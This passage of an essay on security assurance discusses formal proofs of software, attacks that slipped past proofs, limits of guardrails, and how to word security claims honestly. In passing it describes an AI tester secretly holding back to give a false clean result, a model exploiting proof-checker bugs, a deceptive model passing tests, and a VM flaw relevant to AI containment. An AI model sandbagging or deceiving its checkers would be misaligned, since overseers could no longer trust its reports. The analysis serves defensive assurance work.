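The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of the type Schell had wanted, which controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code can do only what its specification allows. This rules out crashes, endless loops and writes outside the proper memory, whatever calls a hostile program makes to the kernel. Later proofs showed that the specification itself enforces access rules, so a program can't read or change data without permission.

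*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof effort also gave a rare measurement of what testing misses. Testing and ordinary use had found 16 bugs in the code, and the attempt to prove it correct found another 144.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of hand-written machine instructions, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors. The proof also can't show that the specification describes what the kernel's users need, so that has to be assumed too.

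AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google's fuzzers regularly test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from those libraries. Each fuzzing test became a specification, and Claude had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful fraction of them.

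The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports a similar result on a blockchain, where formal verification found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in a direct search.

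Those guarantees do not cover inputs of 64 MB or more, programs that do several things at once, code that a program loads while it runs, or faulty hardware. They apply to versions built for RISC-V processors, but most servers use other kinds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a different project that has begun to produce proofs for the more common x86 processors.

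Such a proof would not have ruled out the swap in the file server, because the swap doesn't crash anything and the model covers only one action at a time. The owner would need to prove a different specification, such as "the server never sends payroll data to anyone but the two approved employees", in a model that includes simultaneous requests.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, came closer to that kind of claim for the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents proved that the machine code of Signal's main library provides properties such as authentication and keeping past messages secret after an attacker steals a key. The result joins the two types of proof by connecting the security of the protocol on paper to the program that people run. The proof has about 6.5 million lines, and readers have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor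 descriptions that it rests on.

### Where attackers got around the proofs

WPA2 secured most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. A device joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key, and researchers proved in 2005 that an eavesdropper can't learn that key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that works without the key. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key and starts a packet counter. If the access point gets no reply, it resends the third message, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts the counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply. The device then encrypts new packets with the same random-looking bits as old ones, which is the mistake the Soviet services made when they reused one-time pads. The proof was still correct, since the key stayed secret, but its model didn't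 include installing the key.

Bluetooth failed in a related way. Two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number so the owner can check that nobody has interfered. Real devices calculate that number from the *x* coordinates only. As Koblitz and Menezes explain, Yehuda Lindell's 2009 proof treated each point as a single object, in effect as if the number depended on both coordinates. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann replaced the *y* coordinates with zero. The displayed numbers still matched, and one time in four both devices ended up with a key of zero.

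Machine checking does not prevent this sort of error. Several teams, some using automated tools, had analyzed TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that in one mode of the protocol, an attacker could still mislead a client about whom it was talking to.

Spectre violated an assumption about hardware that almost nobody had noticed making. Before a program reads from a table, it checks that the requested position is inside the table. While the processor waits for the result, it guesses that the check will pass and reads ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but by then it may have read a secret byte beyond the end of the table and fetched a piece of memory whose location depends on that byte. That piece now loads faster than the others, so an attacker who times them can work out the byte. A proof that the program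 never reads outside the table could still be correct, because under the official description of the processor's instructions it never does. The seL4 team had said that their proof of confidentiality did not cover timing leaks.

Verified programs also depend on other software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols.

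A more recent test had the same outcome. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct with the proof checker Lean. The agent didn't know the program had a proof. It ran fuzzers about 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But a 156-byte file could make the program request a huge amount of memory and crash, because nobody had verified the part that reads file headers. A similar file exposed a memory flaw in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

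The compiler for a memory-safe language such as Rust accepts a program only if it can ensure that the program stays within its own memory. Programmers can turn off some of these checks by marking passages as "unsafe", and software that controls hardware directly needs such passages. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unsafe passage of a virtual machine monitor, the program that separates cloud customers who share a computer. A hostile customer could use the flaw to write into the host machine's memory and crash it, but the model did not manage to build an exploit that took control of the host. The flaw matters for AI containment because developers also use virtual machines to confine AI agents.

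None of these attacks broke the proved part. Fonseca's team and the Claude agent both looked for bugs in the verified code and found none. This is encouraging, but the proofs are stronger evidence than the failed searches.

### Does every set of guardrails have to fail?

Some researchers have used mathematics to argue the opposite, that no defense can be complete. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, considers guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system will answer. Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some prompts will evade it and make the system reveal what its owner wants to withhold.

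The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. For a large enough *n*, the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits" is true of many prompts, but no checker can prove it for any of them. If one could, a short program could search for the first such proof and print the prompt in it. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about log *n* bits to store *n*, so it would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the proof.

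That reasoning is sound, but the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt asks for bomb instructions or whether a filter lets it through. Vassilev's theorem also applies to a guardrail that accepts ten approved prompts and blocks everything else. There are facts about blocked prompts that this guardrail can't prove, but it still lets no forbidden prompt through.

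A second theorem extends the argument to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. One branch of its proof covers the case where the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker does not verify the statement, although the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev also makes a more persuasive informal argument. Language is ambiguous, and a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. This is a reason to expect filters based on meaning to make mistakes, as the twelve broken defenses for language models did, but it doesn't show that every possible guardrail must fail. Vassilev adds that the theorems don't give attackers a method, and recommends that owners keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

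*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more relevant limit, on guardrails that examine the programs an AI agent tries to run. No guardrail algorithm can be both sound, meaning it blocks every dangerous program, and complete, meaning it blocks only dangerous ones. The standard reason is that such a guardrail would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general. To learn whether a harmless program ever finishes, one could add a dangerous action to its end and check whether the guardrail blocks the combined program. A sound and complete guardrail would block it if the harmless part finishes and allow it otherwise.

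An owner can still have a sound guardrail by accepting that it will block some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit in its title. *Pandora's Toolbox* also proves that a finite list of permitted programs can be sound, but a finite list of forbidden ones can't. These theorems concern guardrails that must judge every possible program, so they don't conflict with seL4, whose developers verified one program that they had written with the proof in mind. CaMeL similarly avoids the problem by fixing the assistant's plan in advance instead of judging whether each email is malicious.

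### Can anyone test the assumptions?

With a security proof, the owner doesn't have to estimate how clever an attacker might be, as long as the attacker stays within the proof's model. The assurance gap then depends on whether the proof's assumptions are true, and a stronger attacker may be better at finding one that is false.

The easiest assumption to remove is trust in whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker will reject it. An AI tester that secretly holds back can produce a false clean result, but an AI that fails to find a valid proof has nothing to show. A weak and simple program can therefore check the work of a much stronger AI. The checker can still have flaws. Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, which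 has since been renamed Rocq and is the checker Anthropic's project used. An AI trying to deceive its users might look for another. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers would make that harder.

Someone also has to check that the AI proved the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that when a language model turns code into a mathematical model and proves facts about that model, the proof may not hold for the code, because the two may differ. Proofs about the compiled program, like those for Signal and the 123 libraries, avoid this danger. People still have to read the specification, but reading 26,000 lines is much less work than reading 6.5 million.

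Testers can also test a specification. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it met a specification of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases. This is good evidence about random programs, but an attacker would look for the roughly 850 programs whose results differed, or for a kind of program that the random generator never produces.

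Hardware is harder to check. Engineers can run random programs on a chip and compare the results with the model, but no number of those tests would have revealed Spectre, because the processor discards its wrong guesses and gives correct results. An attacker may even be able to make a true assumption false. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in adjacent rows. It worked on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The assumption that memory keeps what a program writes there holds in ordinary use, but a hostile program can break it without violating any rule in the specification.

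For the hardness of mathematical problems, the only test is more years of public attack, with all the limits of that evidence.

Testing a proof's assumptions therefore depends on the testers' ideas again, but they have less to examine. For a verified sandbox, they could skip the proved code and spend all their time on the specification, the startup code, the checker and the chip. They could also attack assumptions that are already written down, such as "memory keeps what a program writes there". But before 2018, hardly anyone would have thought to write down the assumption that a processor leaves no trace of work it does on a guess and then discards.

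## Writing a security claim that matches its evidence

The owner of a defense may have a clean penetration test, a scan by an AI model and a proof that covers part of the code. Customers want a one-sentence summary, and "two testers found no way in" easily turns into "nobody can get in".

### Assurance cases

Engineers in other fields write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some property in a particular setting. They call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and AI developers have adopted that name. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

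An assurance case splits a main claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough for a test or proof to support. It also records defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate a claim if true. For the office file server, the main claim might be that only the two approved employees can read the payroll during the next six months. One smaller claim is that the server refuses every forbidden request, supported by the consultants' clean test. A defeater is that a user might swap a file between the server's check and its next step. Someone then has to answer that doubt or mark it as open, but the case will still omit any doubts that nobody has thought of.

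*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a published safety case template for AI. The template's top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two further claims, that the model would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Feakins and colleagues object that the template cites evidence for the claim about novel attacks without arguing why the evidence supports it. That argument is badly needed, because a model's failure at known attacks doesn't by itself show that it can't invent new ones.

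A case can also make a deliberately modest claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company is deciding whether to fund more work on the agent, not whether to release it, so the case claims only that someone could argue for the agent's safety after the company builds certain controls and collects evidence that they work.

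The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share some of this worry. Safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", in which a case merely approves a decision without scrutinizing it. Feakins and colleagues propose starting the case when design begins and maintaining it until the system retires. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash.

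### How Anthropic's ratings fared

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders a written argument to examine. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", based partly on the belief that the model could not deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating but found several of the smaller claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In a separate review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating, for catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

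In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less sure of its assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its filters. One of the protections behind the old rating was partly switched off, even though the argument for that rating may have looked sound.

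### What a claim has to contain

A useful claim tells readers what would prove it wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a phrase so elastic that nobody could ever show that an attacker met the description. A claim about a tested system needs at least these parts:

- The property, such as "no customer can read another customer's documents". "Secure" is not a property.
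- The attacker's skill, access and budget, including any AI model the attacker may use. A certificate's attacker level compresses much of this into a number.
- The techniques the testers tried, and how they counted attempts. Kaur notes that Anthropic reported four harmful results from 328 prompts for its older model Claude 2. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the responses were harmful.
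- The version tested and the date. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the situation on July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.
- The confidence, kept apart from the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues compare a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts are right 19 times in 20. The 95% describes the forecasting, not the weather.
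- The events that void the claim, such as a change to the code, the release of a stronger AI model or the discovery of a false assumption.

Pavlovic (2015), in *Towards a Science of Trust*, writes that "every security claim has a lifetime", because people later refine the model of the system and think of new attacks. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable product and people who manage each change. Because AI agents can alter software faster than people can update the case by hand, the paper recommends that the case itself track changed assumptions and events that invalidate it.

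A security claim also needs a fixed expiry date, because its owner may not notice an event that invalidates it. Anthropic missed the gap in its filters for months, and a criminal group would not announce that it had built a better attack tool.

### Observed, extrapolated and proved claims

Claims also differ in how far they go beyond the test results.

| Grade | What it claims | What it needs | How it can fail |
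|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | These testers failed, with this access, time and method | An accurate record of the test | The record is wrong |
| Extrapolated | Attackers up to a stated margin beyond the testers would probably fail too | A measured trend, or another reason to expect the margin to hold | The trend breaks, or attackers use a new method |
| Proved | No attacker within a stated model can succeed | A checked proof and a specification that people can read | The real system differs from the model |

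A claim about what a test found stays true when a stronger attacker appears, because it describes a past test. But readers usually want to know about future attacks, and anyone who predicts those from a test that found no problems is extrapolating.

An extrapolated claim should therefore state its margin, such as ten times the testers' budget. Anthropic's first sabotage report (2025) described the risk as of that summer. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied the assessment to future models, but only within a specified scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for grading AI companies' safety plans, asks companies to use forecasts based on past progress to justify the size of any margin they leave for later improvements to a model.

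*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats a system as a list of properties to establish and counts a property as proved only if it has a proof. If 30 of 40 properties have proofs, the other 10 stay unproved no matter how long people test them.

### From test results to wording

Docket is a hypothetical online service that stores contracts for law firms. Its owner wants to claim that no firm can read another firm's documents, and has three kinds of evidence.

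The company first had an AI model search the source code. With the first $200 of computing, the model found four flaws that exposed other firms' documents. It found two more by the time spending reached $2,000, and one more by $20,000. Engineers repaired all seven, and another $20,000 search found nothing.

Two consultants then spent 400 hours on the repaired version, with the source code and an ordinary customer account, and found no way to read another firm's documents. In an earlier exercise of the same length, they had found nine of the 12 flaws the company had planted in a copy of Docket.

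A machine-checked proof shows that the code controlling who may open a document, 3,000 of Docket's 90,000 lines, never approves a user who is not on the document's access list. The proof assumes that requests arrive one at a time and that the compiler and processor work correctly. It doesn't cover code that bypasses this check. The consultants looked for such code and found none, so that part of the argument rests only on observation.

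In the AI tests, each tenfold increase in spending yielded half as many new flaws as the one before. As a rough extrapolation, an attacker who spent $200,000 on the same model might expect to find 0.5 more flaws. If flaws turn up at random, that means a 39% chance of finding at least one. The consultants have since searched too, and if they find three quarters of such flaws, as they did with the planted ones, the expected number falls to 0.125 and the chance to 12%.

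A marketing department might write:

> Independent experts, advanced AI and mathematical proof confirm that Docket is secure against hackers.

This is an overclaim. It names no property and sets no limit on the attacker, and the proof covers one line in thirty. A lawyer might replace it with:

> Docket follows industry best practice to provide robust protection against evolving threats.

This is vacuous, because even a disastrous breach would not contradict it. A claim that matches the evidence is longer:

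> This statement covers one property of Docket 5.2 on December 1, 2026: no customer firm can read another firm's documents. In testing, two consultants with the source code and a customer account failed to break this property in 400 hours. They tried forged links, stolen login tokens and simultaneous requests, and had earlier found nine of 12 planted flaws. A $20,000 search by AI model M also found nothing, after the company repaired seven flaws from an earlier search. By extrapolation, an outsider who spent $200,000 on model M would have a 10% to 40% chance of finding a way in, assuming that a trend in only seven flaws continues. A proof shows that the code that decides who may open a document never approves a user who is not on its access list, if requests arrive one at a time and the compiler and processor work correctly. This statement expires on June 1, 2027, or sooner if the code changes,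 a model stronger than M becomes available, someone publishes a relevant new kind of attack, or an assumption proves false.

The statement does not cover Docket's own staff, its cloud provider, or a thief who logs in with a lawyer's stolen password. It also does not cover attackers who want to alter or delete documents, a government with a larger budget or a private model, or a superintelligence. However, even a superintelligence could not make the proved lines of code approve the wrong user while the proof's assumptions hold.

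New models arrive so often that the statement might be out of date within weeks, and the company would then have to repeat at least the AI search. Publishing a 40% figure would also make Docket look worse than a rival that published only the slogan, which gives companies a reason to prefer slogans.

### Evidence that can fail together

The 12% estimate assumes that the consultants find flaws the AI missed as reliably as they found the planted ones. If the flaws the AI missed are also hard for people to find, the consultants' clean result adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays near 39%. The company should use the higher figure until it has evidence that the consultants can find what the AI misses.

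*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows why measuring how often searches agree may not reveal whether repeated searching would find every flaw. It describes two hypothetical search methods. In both, an average attempt finds 10% of the flaws, and the results of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1. With one method, every flaw has some chance of discovery, so endless repetition finds them all. With the other, each attempt has a 19% chance of finding each flaw in a group that makes up about 53% of the total, and no chance of finding the rest. A tester who knew only the average and the correlation could not tell whether nearly half the flaws were out of reach.

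Shared causes do less harm when an argument needs several different claims to be true at once. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, however they are related. But this limit grows quickly as claims are added. To be 95% confident in a seven-part fragment of a safety case, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, and they doubted that anyone could reach that for judgments about the future.

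It helps to ask what single fact would make all the evidence for a claim misleading. The consultants and the AI both read Docket's source code, so both would miss a trap door added by the compiler. The proof wouldn't rule it out either, because it assumes a correct compiler. An owner could address this by having someone examine the compiled program.

The case for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar weak point. A model that deliberately hid dangerous behavior could pass its tests and go through weeks of public use without a known incident. Both kinds of evidence therefore depend on Anthropic's belief that the model could not deceive people well enough to do this, and more weeks without a known incident would do little to test that belief.

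### Herley's argument about necessary measures

An honest claim about Docket can be shown to be false, for example by a break-in. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that much security advice can't be disproved in this way.

Herley's argument, like Dijkstra's remark about bugs, starts from an asymmetry: an attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Nobody can refute the claim that a password must be long to be secure, because that would require showing that some short password is secure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online store for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the claim.

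New attacks can therefore justify new measures, but no observation can show that an old measure is unnecessary, so measures accumulate and can become impossible to follow. For example, a person with 100 different random passwords of modest strength would have to memorize as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The milder claim that a measure "improves security" has the same weakness. If people who adopt the measure suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its supporters can answer that it is a backup, which helps only when other defenses fail, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks.

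Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For instance, someone could claim that after a website's encrypted password file leaks, accounts with long passwords will be broken into less often than the rest. The claim is wrong if they are broken into just as often.

In *Uncertainty in security*, Dekker (2025) accepts the argument and sees its effects in a widely used American security framework, which by his count grew from 400 recommended measures to about 1,200. He worries that measures of unknown value are making systems more fragile. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers. That case also shows a limit to Herley's point, because people can observe that a measure does harm even though nobody can observe that it is unnecessary.

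Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reject the standard of proof in *Practicing a Science of Security*, a reply to a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot. They argue that philosophers of science have largely abandoned refutation as the test of a good claim. Meteorologists, for example, can't stage hurricanes but still learn from the ones that happen. They say researchers should ask how well the evidence supports a generalization. By that standard, fifteen quiet years are weak evidence that a short password is good enough at that store, and similar records from a million customers would be much stronger. This reply shows that people can have good reasons to drop a measure, but Herley is still right that those reasons will never be conclusive.

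Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts that no guarantee is final and proposes using each successful attack to correct the claim it disproved. After Spectre, for example, researchers knew that a full proof of confidentiality for the seL4 kernel would also have to cover timing. Over time, this process gives a more accurate account of which defenses are sufficient, but it does not help anyone identify measures they could drop.

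Deadlines are useful in warnings as well as assurances. The warning "Someone will break into Docket" can't be refuted unless it includes a deadline, such as "by June 2027."

### Should the claim include a number?

Dekker would probably object to the 10% to 40% range in Docket's statement. He distinguishes risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know too little to guess. He thinks calculations of cyber risk can work over short periods in isolated, well-defined settings, but not in general. An attack that nobody has imagined is the extreme case of uncertainty, since there is no record of similar attacks to count and no mechanism to analyze.

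Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates less arbitrary by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their answers in rounds. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than one that uses human experts. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time, especially if its members are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

The argument for estimating a probability is that the owner has to decide whether to release the product anyway. Kaur gives the standard rule. If releasing an unsafe product would cost 100 times as much as delaying a safe one, release is the better choice only if the probability that the product is unsafe is below about 1%. An owner who releases it without giving a probability has still acted as if the probability were below that threshold. Herley also considers probabilities very useful in practice, as long as they come with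 realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources.

The decision often does not depend on the exact probability of a breach. If Docket's owner expects someone to spend $200,000 on an attack, and a breach would cost 100 times as much as a delay, then the company should wait whether that probability is 10% or 40%.

For an attack that nobody has imagined, one adviser might put the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, and no evidence could show who is right. The 1% threshold lies between these estimates, so the release decision would depend on which adviser the owner listened to. The owner can avoid relying on either estimate by making a breach less damaging, for example by letting each law firm encrypt its most sensitive contracts with a key that Docket never holds. If a breach is then only five times as bad as a delay, the threshold rises to about 17%, and both advisers would support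 the release.
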